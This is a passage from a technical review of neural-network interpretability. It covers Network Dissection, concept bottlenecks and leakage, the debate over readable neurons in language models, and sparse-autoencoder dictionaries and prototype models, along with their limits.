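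Human raters also checked the names, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For units in the last convolutional layer that people found interpretable, raters approved 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method is therefore most reliable for the later layers, which researchers usually use to compare networks.

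Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability mainly by its number of distinct detectors. If 30 units all match "dog", they add 30 to the layer's total number of detectors but only 1 to this count.

### Two comparisons of training with and without labels

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) examined 12 self-supervised networks, each trained on a different problem, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, ordering video frames, or predicting the sound that goes with a picture. Eleven of the networks used AlexNet or a close variant, so Zhou and colleagues could compare them with label-trained networks of nearly the same design.

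An AlexNet trained to classify scenes into 365 categories had the largest number of distinct detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that the training task requires. The network trained to predict sounds had detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. Texture may be enough for a network that only has to colour black-and-white photographs.

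That colourisation network had almost no colour detectors, even though it had to predict colour. Its input was always grey, so its units never received any colour to respond to, although the network could still learn that leafy textures are usually green. The scarcity of colour detectors therefore reflects its input at least as much as its target.

In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) obtained a different result with newer methods. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with a contrastive loss. In the version without labels, each photograph's only partner was another view of itself. In the other versions, 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the photographs had labels, and photographs with the same label also counted as partners. They compared these networks with one trained with cross-entropy on all the labels.

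The contrastive network trained without labels had more detectors in total, and so more readable units, than the cross-entropy network. But it was less accurate on the original task, classifying ImageNet, with a linear readout (71.1% against 76.5%). Among the contrastive networks, the total rose with the share of labelled photographs, so labels added detectors when the loss stayed the same. The choice of loss was enough to outweigh this effect.

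The distinct count, which the 2017 study relied on, showed no clear trend with labels and was highest for the network with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical to interpretability. Their results support this conclusion more strongly for the variety of concepts than for the total number of detectors.

Besides using different counts, the two studies differ in other ways that could affect the outcome. The 2017 study tested AlexNets, and its self-supervised networks had learned from a range of image and video collections. The 2021 study used a deeper network and the same photographs throughout. Self-supervised training had also improved considerably between the two studies. In 2017, the label-trained networks had more object detectors and much better features for classifying new datasets. When Zhou and colleagues plotted classification performance against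 the number of object detectors, the label-trained and self-supervised networks formed separate clusters. The early self-supervised networks may have lacked object detectors because they had not learned much about objects.

### Readability without any change in accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the representation do. An influential earlier paper had found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random combinations of them.

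"Network Dissection" applied a random rotation *Q* to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, replacing each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. When the rotation was applied gradually, the number fell as the angle grew. The directions the network had learned as its units were therefore much easier to interpret than arbitrary ones.

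Like any rotation, this one leaves the answers of a linear readout unchanged if its weights *w* rotate too:

(*Qw*) · (*Qz*) = *w* · *z*.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated representation by freezing the lower layers of an AlexNet and retraining the layers above them from new starting weights. The original network was 50.3% accurate at recognising scenes. Retraining raised this to 51.9% with the unrotated representation and 51.7% with the rotated one.

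Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the components of a representation are readable. The experiment resembles Eastwood and colleagues' test of mixed robot-arm factors on a large scale, but a trained network supplied the readable version without anyone listing the factors.

The equation is also a reason to doubt that labels make units readable. Many self-supervised losses stay the same when the final vector rotates, and cross-entropy stays the same when the vector and the readout rotate together, so neither kind of loss favors aligning components with concepts. A more likely explanation for readable units is that convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This gives individual units a role in the computation that a random mixture of them lacks, with or without labels.

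### Architecture, width and the list of concepts

If the design of the network helps to align units with concepts, then changing the design should change the count even when the training target stays the same. Several of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues isolate such changes, and the experiment by Dai and colleagues isolates the share of labels:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on distinct detectors |
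|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | AlexNet, scene labels | Little change |
| Batch normalisation added | AlexNet, scene labels | Large drop |
| Last convolutional layer widened from 256 to 768 units | Scene labels, nearly the same accuracy | Many more |
| The same layer widened further, to as many as 2,048 units | Scene labels | No significant increase |
| ImageNet photographs and labels replaced with scenes | Network design | More |
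| Share of labels raised from 0% to 100% | ResNet-50, contrastive loss, photographs | No clear trend |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training, and it raised accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it helps the units rotate as the network learns, with an effect similar to their random rotation. The wider network also had a simpler set of final layers, so width may not explain all of its extra detectors.

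The training target has a clearer effect on which concepts the units match. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 units kept their concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When they fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, which makes sense because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

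The list of concepts also favours some training targets over others. Broden has 584 objects and 468 scenes, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. If a network had 150 texture units, each responding to a different texture, its distinct count could include no more than 47 of them. Scenes tend to contain many kinds of object, so the units of a network trained to recognise scenes can match far more of the listed concepts. Part of the gap between label-trained and self-supervised networks in 2017 may reflect this imbalance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any concept absent from the list, such as the corner of a room. It also misses concepts that several units represent together.

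### Concept bottlenecks

Engineers can build named components into a network instead of searching for them after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-interpretable" for networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction, and lists concept-based networks as one of five types. The concept bottleneck, a strict design of this type, predicts named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

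Koh and colleagues set out the standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An encoder *g* turns an image *x* into concept scores, and a readout *f* turns the scores into an answer, *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires labels for every concept as well as for the target. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them. In independent training, the readout learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an encoder that has already finished training. In joint training, the two learn together by minimising

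target loss + *λ* × concept loss,

where a larger *λ* puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

Suppose a bottleneck distinguishes mugs from bowls with two concepts, and its readout computes

3 × (has a handle) + 1 × (is tall) − 2,

answering "mug" if the result is positive. In one photograph the handle is behind the mug, and the encoder gives scores of 0.1 for the handle and 0.9 for tallness. The result is −0.8, so the answer is "bowl". A person who knows that there is a handle can change the first score to 1. The result becomes 1.9 and the answer changes to "mug", with no retraining. In an ordinary classifier, a handle that a probe could decode might be unused, so changing it might not change the answer.

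Whether the bottlenecks were less accurate than a standard network depended on the task. In identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, the standard network was right about 82.5% of the time, the jointly trained bottleneck about 80%, and the other two versions about 76%. In grading knee arthritis from X-rays, the bottlenecks had slightly lower errors than the standard network. Replacing the predicted values of just two of the ten clinical concepts with the true ones lowered the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

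A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in a feature that nobody listed, a readout with perfect concept values still can't tell them apart. The representation is especially task-specific because people have chosen both the target and the properties the network may use to predict it.

Leakage lets the network get round that limit. Concept scores are usually fractions rather than yes-or-no answers, and the exact fraction can carry information unrelated to the concept. An encoder might give a handle score of 0.99 to white mugs and 0.91 to blue ones. A person would read both as "has a handle", but a flexible readout could use the difference to recover the colour. Ten fractions can carry many more bits than the maximum of 10 that ten yes-or-no answers allow.

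Joint training rewards leakage whenever the additional information improves the answer. Leakage can also occur with sequential training. For example, an encoder may be less confident about blue mugs because it saw few of them, and a readout trained on its scores can exploit that pattern. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully prevent this.

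Leakage weakens both of the bottleneck's advantages. The explanation "it has a handle" is incomplete if the answer also depended on colour information hidden in the score. Correction is also less reliable, because replacing 0.91 with 1 removes the colour information along with any error about the handle, which may make the answer worse.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the readout uses it limits how much information can leak, but also discards real uncertainty, such as whether a half-hidden handle is there. Independent training avoids teaching the readout to use hidden information, because the readout learns only from true concept labels. Another approach adds unnamed components alongside the concepts to carry other useful information. This can restore accuracy, but part of the answer then depends on components that a person can't read.

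### Neurons in language models

A concept bottleneck is readable because people name its concepts. General-purpose language models are nearly the opposite, since they learn mainly by predicting the next word in a huge variety of text. Their neurons are the hidden units in the MLPs, the blocks that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's representation of that token.

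For several years, most researchers thought these neurons were a poor place to look for concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate dictionary of concepts from the model's activity.

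In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. The debate became much wider that October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the original evidence for superposition had been misread.

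Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with architectural improvements that had become common since its release, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the improved version. If others judge the neurons the same way, this is strong evidence that a network's design can determine whether its units are easy to interpret. The result also fits the earlier Network Dissection findings, in which Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) had fewer distinct detectors than every other design except AlexNet.

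Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. Larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car, where a smaller one might have a single neuron for cars in general. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars did so because they share a V shape.

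Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its history explains why these belong together, but someone who saw only the final neuron might well have counted two jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on any single score.

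In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more specific claims on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

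*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a research programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper, although its inputs alone look like an arbitrary mixture. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

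A neuron that does one thing at a time is easier to interpret than the older view implied, but interpreting a whole model also depends on how many neurons take part. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear name, a list of 286,000 names would not explain a prediction to anyone.

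In the same study, neurons in two mixture-of-experts models seemed selective largely because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. When an ordinary clustering method grouped the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because researchers can know roughly what each neuron responds to and still understand little about how the neurons work together.

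Claims about readable units also need a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues is one useful control because it measures how many detectors the method finds in rotated directions instead of the network's own units.

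None of the language-model studies compares a general-purpose model with one of the same design trained for a single labelled task, so they can't show which kind of training makes neurons more readable. They do make it hard to argue that general-purpose training leaves neurons unreadable. Cammarata's work on Inception v1 is evidence against the claim that training on a known target is enough to make a network readable, because the original network was trained on labels and its last layer was still nearly impossible to read.

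Readable neurons are also not always the best tool for a known task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, using descriptions of what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. This method needed no labelled examples and generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labels usually did better still.

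## Can general-purpose features be made explicit afterwards?

An engineer who has labels for a property can fit a linear probe to a frozen encoder and get one number that represents the property. Someone who has no labels, or doesn't know in advance which properties matter, needs a method that finds the properties in the features. Several methods are designed to do this, but a mathematical result limits what any of them can guarantee.

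### What unlabelled data can't determine

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't single out the true factors behind it without further assumptions. In the earlier example of an object's angle, *z*₁, and brightness, *z*₂, suppose that the two vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Now rescale the two mixtures from that example:

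*c*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *c*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Suppose one model generates images from the angle and brightness, and another starts from the mixtures, calculates the angle and brightness from them, and then generates images in the same way. Both models produce each image with the same probability, so no number of images can show which pair is the true one. For factors with other distributions, the proof stretches each factor into a bell curve, rotates the result and undoes the stretching.

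The proof rules out a method that works for every set of factors, but a method can still work under extra assumptions. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier work has used. One is that the mixing is linear and the factors don't follow bell curves. For example, two independent factors spread evenly over the same range fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which knowing one coordinate narrows the range of the other. The mixtures are therefore no longer independent, which makes the rotation detectable. If an encoder fully reached LeJEPA's target, the isotropic Gaussian, rotations would not be detectable this way.

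When the mixing is nonlinear, researchers can restrict the form of the mixing function or use extra information, such as the time or setting of each observation. Other methods rely on interventions that change some of the factors, which requires some control over how the data arise.

### Separating the variables a task needs

Zheng and colleagues aim to separate the variables a task needs from all the others, which is less than recovering every variable fully. This may be enough for a robot grasping a mug, for example, because grasping depends on the mug's position but not on the lighting. The researchers assume that each observation is an unknown invertible function of the true variables, and that a task's outcome is another function of those variables. They then count how many variables affect each task.

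Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the data vary enough, a task depends on at least as many of a general model's variables as of the true ones. In the example, suppose the task depends only on the angle, *z*₁ = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/√2. A model that uses the two mixtures, *c*₁ and *c*₂, needs both of them, although the true description needs only one variable. They also prove that if tasks depend on no more of the model's variables than of the true ones, the variables the model uses for a task are an invertible function of the relevant true variables alone, which excludes the mixtures.

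The guarantee covers groups of variables rather than single ones. If the task depends on both angle and brightness, the model can still mix the two. The variables that a task doesn't use can also stay mixed, so a model whose variables are *z*₁ and *z*₁ + *z*₂ would satisfy the theorem for the angle task. The guarantee doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the method uses the tasks as well as the images, and the tasks provide some of the information that labels would.

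In practice nobody knows the true number of variables, so Zheng and colleagues add a penalty for using many. On simulated data in which a fifth of the variables mattered, the variables they recovered captured most of the relevant information and little of the rest. On computer-generated photographs of cats, the penalty isolated changes such as adding glasses or a hat, while without it the cat's colour changed too. The evidence for this is a visual comparison of examples. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and the paper doesn't analyse how many examples a real model would need.

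### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder relies on another assumption, that any one input contains only a few of a large number of possible concepts. It takes a vector *a* from a frozen encoder and computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *a* + *b*_enc) and *â* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of *z* are activations, and there are usually many more of them than components of *a*. Each activation multiplies one column of *W*_dec, a fixed vector called a dictionary entry, and the sum of these products rebuilds the original vector. In the basic version described by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, training minimises

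‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large activations and pushes most of them to zero. Another common version drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the entries (1, 0) for "mug", (0, 1) for "red" and (0.71, 0.71) for "red mug". To rebuild the vector (1, 1), the autoencoder can activate the first two entries by 1 each, at a penalty of 2*λ*, or the third by 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Both reconstructions are equally good, so training favours the combined entry. If most mugs in the data are red, the dictionary may end up with "red mug" where a person would list two concepts. Sparsity narrows down the possible descriptions of the data, but the one with the lowest penalty may not match the words people use.

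### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2. The version they studied turns a photograph into 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. Of these tokens, 256 correspond to one patch each, one summarises the image, and four, called "registers", belong to no particular patch.

They collected the tokens of about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, including altered copies, as the rows of a matrix *A*. They then looked for activations *Z* and a dictionary *D* that minimise ‖*A* − *ZD*‖², with eight active entries per token and no negative activations. They also required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real tokens. To make this practical, they built the entries from 128,000 cluster centres that summarise the tokens. The reconstruction *ZD* reproduces more than 88% of the tokens' variance.

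A dictionary like this makes it possible to rewrite any linear readout in terms of its entries. A readout with weights *w* gives a token *a* the score *a* · *w*. Replacing the token with its reconstruction gives

score ≈ *z*₁(*d*₁ · *w*) + *z*₂(*d*₂ · *w*) + …,

where *d*ⱼ is a dictionary entry and *d*ⱼ · *w* is its weight for this task. In a readout for mugs, an entry for curved handles might have a weight of 1.5 and an entry for wood grain a weight of −0.4. A token that activates them by 2 and 0.5 scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and a person can see where the 2.8 came from. Fel and colleagues measure an entry's importance for a task by multiplying its weight by its average activation.

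The two sides of the equation differ by the readout's response to whatever the reconstruction missed. The reconstruction missed less than 12% of the variance, but a readout can depend on directions with little variance, so the missing share of a score could be larger or smaller than 12%.

Fel and colleagues applied this method to readouts for classification, segmentation and depth. The three tasks often had few dictionary entries in common. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary and depth the smallest, probably in part because a readout for a thousand classes has many more outputs. The 100 most important entries for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen entries were, and they spanned fewer dimensions.

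For several animal classes, including rabbits and foxes, one of the three most important entries was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It became inactive when the animal was removed from the picture, so it wasn't a detector for grass or sky. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts. A heatmap of where the entry is active would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

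In segmentation, the 50 most important dictionary entries all fired along object outlines. To sort the depth entries, the researchers removed particular cues from photographs, such as shadows or fine texture, and recorded which entries changed. The entries fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and abrupt changes in fine detail, although some entries responded to more than one cue. DINOv2 was trained without depth labels, yet the dictionary separates its depth information into cues that vision scientists already recognise.

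Hundreds of entries fired only on the registers and seemed to represent properties of the whole photograph, such as its lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. Few people would have included these in a list of concepts for an image classifier. The entries also don't align with DINOv2's 768 original components. This fits the earlier explanation for readable neurons, because the network applies no separate nonlinear function to each component of its final vectors.

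### Evidence against a purely sparse picture

The sparse autoencoder represents a token as a sum of a few nearly independent directions. Fel and colleagues report several findings that don't fit this description. Three dictionary entries were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Other entries came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts, which suggests a single scale with two ends. The dictionary was also more clustered than a random one, whereas the sparse account predicts that directions will be spread as far apart as possible.

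The clustering is weaker evidence than the always-active entries. Fel and colleagues note that an autoencoder that minimises squared error may place more entries where the tokens vary most, so some of the clustering could come from the method.

They propose that a token is instead a sum of several mixtures. The token for a patch showing a rabbit might combine a position among landmark animals with one among landmark colours and one among landmark textures. One argument for this is that each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the network adds the heads' outputs together. If the proposal is right, a concept is a place rather than a direction, so moving a token far enough along the "rabbit" direction would take it away from anything the network normally produces.

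In one test, Fel and colleagues rebuilt the tokens of an image as weighted averages of a few landmarks. Ten landmarks per image gave a lower error than the sparse autoencoder. The comparison somewhat favours the landmarks, because they are chosen for each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other structures could produce the same patterns. They also prove that a sum of mixtures can generally be divided into parts in more than one way, so the impossibility problem recurs in a new form. They suggest using information from earlier layers to choose between the divisions.

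### Concept layers on a frozen encoder

An engineer can add a concept layer to a frozen encoder, using a list of concepts chosen in advance rather than discovered in the features. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models (2022) find a direction for each listed concept, either from labelled examples or from the text encoder of a model such as CLIP. The concept's score measures how far an image's vector points in that direction, and a linear readout computes the answer from the scores. Label-free concept bottleneck models (2023) need no concept labels. A language model writes the list, and the concept layer is trained to match CLIP's similarity between each image and each phrase.

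*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order by finding concepts before naming them. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features, names each entry after the word whose text vector is closest to it, and fits a linear classifier to the named entries. All three methods still need labels for the final task.

If the concept scores are linear, adding the concept layer can't improve on the best linear readout of the original features. Let *C* be the matrix whose rows are the concept directions. The scores are *Ca*, and a readout with weights *v* computes *v* · *Ca* = (*C*ᵀ*v*) · *a*, which is also a linear readout of the original features. With ten concepts and 768 components, the readout can use only ten of the 768 dimensions. Some post-hoc models therefore add a second path from the original features to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. Concept scores can also leak information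 beyond the named concepts, as they do in bottlenecks trained from the start.

The activations of a sparse autoencoder are not linear in the features, because of the ReLU or the selection of the largest values. A linear readout of them can therefore do better than one of the original vector. Olson and colleagues tested this by fitting linear classifiers to both kinds of features on ImageNet and applying them to four other collections of images from ImageNet classes (accuracies in per cent):

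| Encoder | Features | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Hard photos | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 | Sparse | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | Original | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP | Sparse | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | Original | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet | Sparse | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

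The sparse features did better in only 7 of the 15 comparisons, so the paper's claim that they outperform the original features on unfamiliar images is too strong. For DINOv2, they scored 3.6 points higher on hard photographs but nearly nine points lower on artworks. The sparse vectors were eight times as long as the originals, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because an autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original features. Olson and colleagues say that more tuning might have raised the original features' scores.

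On ImageNet itself, the sparse version loses at most about two points and sometimes gains as much. But we can interpret a classifier that weighs thousands of entries only to the extent that the entries have reliable meanings.

### Prototypes learned from unlabelled recordings

A prototype offers another kind of explanation, a real example that resembles the new one. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) tried this mainly on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It trained the prototypes together with the encoder rather than adding them to a finished one, but without using any diagnoses.

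The model has a bank of 1,000 prototype vectors, and a prototype's activation is its similarity to the encoder's vector for an ECG recording or segment. Training uses SimCLR's contrastive loss, with two ECGs from the same patient as the matching views. The loss compares recordings by their prototype activations, so the prototypes have to capture what distinguishes one patient's recordings from another's.

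For a new task with labels, Song and colleagues measure how much more strongly each prototype responds when a condition is present. They then use a standard assignment algorithm to match 14 prototypes to each condition. They replace each matched prototype with the vector of the most similar training example that has the condition, and fit a logistic readout to the resulting similarities. A doctor can then look at the stored example behind a prediction.

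The table compares four versions on six datasets. The score is the chance that the model ranks a recording with a condition above one without it, averaged over conditions. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Dataset | Prototypes from unlabelled ECGs, frozen | The same, fine-tuned | Prototypes from 20 ECG labels, frozen | Trained only on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.763 | 0.805 |
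| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.696 | 0.790 |
| PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.831 | 0.862 |
| CODE-15% | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.962 |

The frozen prototypes learned from unlabelled recordings beat those pretrained on labels on every dataset, even the last three, whose labels overlap with the pretraining labels. They did slightly better than a prototype model trained from scratch on the task on two datasets and worse on four. After fine-tuning, they performed best on every dataset.

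Song and colleagues also tested whether people find the prototypes convincing. Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes and explanations for 20 recordings, without knowing which model had produced them. They accepted 91.4% of the prototypes learned from unlabelled data and 66.4% of those learned from the task's labels. For whole explanations, the figures were 82.9% and 67.9%. Both differences had a *p*-value of 0.0156, the smallest the test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured the same model both times. However, the model they preferred was the less accurate one on this dataset, PTB-XL. Training on labels had apparently selected examples that help to separate the diagnoses but are not typical of them. The study included only recordings that both models classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a model's mistake.

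All of these models use prototypes, so the effect of readability on performance is better measured against a readout on an encoder with the same design and pretraining method but no prototype layer. With 14 prototypes per condition, ProtoSSL did worse than this baseline on four of the six datasets, usually by a modest amount. With 83 per condition, it matched the baseline on EchoNext when it had at least 8,000 labelled recordings. But EchoNext has 12 conditions, so this took 996 of the 1,000 prototypes in the bank. An explanation that draws on 996 examples is much harder to follow than one that draws on the 168 used at 14 per condition.

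Adding prototypes to an already trained encoder worked less well. When Song and colleagues clustered the features of ECGFounder, a large pretrained ECG model, the resulting prototypes did no better than random prototypes in the same feature space.

### Unstable entries and doubtful names

Someone who names a dictionary's entries wants to find the same entries after training it again. Fel and colleagues build their entries from real tokens because, they point out, ordinary sparse autoencoders produce inconsistent features from one run to the next. This constraint makes the dictionary more reproducible, but it can't establish that the entries are the true factors, because a method can produce the same description every time even when many others are equally good.

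Summary statistics can be stable across training runs even when the learned concepts differ. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, arranged dictionary entries into hierarchies, with general concepts such as "tennis" above specific ones such as "tennis racket". For a standard autoencoder trained on CLIP features, the hierarchy contained 2,120 of the 6,144 entries, with a standard deviation of 42 across three runs. The hierarchies were about the same size each time, but this doesn't show that they contained the same concepts.

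The hierarchies were mostly shallow. Of the six types of autoencoder in the study, only one produced a substantial number of entries below the second level when trained on CLIP. In another type, which has a two-level hierarchy built in, the more specific entries often showed no coherent concept.

Many hierarchies also showed absorption, in which a specific entry is active in place of a general one. For example, "tennis" is inactive in photographs where "tennis racket" is active. Someone who labelled the general entry "tennis" would wrongly conclude that those photographs contain no tennis. Grandien and colleagues excluded the most obvious cases by linking two entries only if the general one was nearly always active alongside the specific one. Even so, the general entry grew weaker as the specific ones grew stronger in a substantial number of groups.

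Automatic naming adds its own errors. The naming method from *Discover-then-Name* gave the label "asheville", an American city, to an entry that mainly responds to birds in flight. In another hierarchy, the entries under "pool" included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. That name is accurate, but it reflects CLIP's training on captions, which places things that share a word close together. A person who expected a visual category would misread it.

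In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well dictionary entries match human concepts. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as breast colour or bill shape. For each attribute, they searched the autoencoder's dictionary for up to three entries that together were active on the photographs with that attribute. They tested four types of autoencoder, trained on CLIP features, with 128 to 4,096 entries. All performed well below a linear probe trained on the original features. When the search could use up to 20 entries, about half of the attributes needed no more than five, and a few needed more than ten.

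The comparison favours the probe over the dictionary. The probe can combine every component of the vector with any weights, while the search treats each entry as either on or off and uses at most three. A linear probe tests whether an attribute is explicit, and the search tests something closer to the stricter condition of a named variable. The gap shows that most of these attributes don't have their own entry or small group of entries. It doesn't show that the autoencoder has lost the information, and the accuracies Olson and colleagues report suggest that much of it remains.

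Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked with a classifier and by eye that the edits had worked. An entry that stands for spots should switch on after this edit. Matched entries responded in the right direction much more often in trained dictionaries than in untrained ones. Entries matched to attributes that the edit was not meant to change also switched on or off in 21% of cases, which the researchers consider low. Unintended changes in the edited images may have caused some of these switches.

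Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test, even when their match with the labels improved. With one common type of autoencoder, the match on bird photographs kept improving up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but this may not apply to a dictionary trained on more than a million images, like the one for DINOv2. Their bird dataset has only about 6,000 training photographs, and for two types of autoencoder the reconstruction error on new photographs rose as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

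Defenders of sparse dictionaries can accept most of these results and still argue that linear probes serve a different purpose. To fit a probe, a researcher must first choose a property and have labels for it, and no one would have chosen "everywhere except the rabbit". Olson and colleagues found 90 entries in one late layer of DINOv2 that each exactly matched a whole group of ImageNet classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments, although the autoencoder never received the groups. A bad name is also easier to correct than a bad entry, since a person can look at the photographs that activate the entry and replace "asheville" with "birds in flight".

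### Explicit for which tasks?

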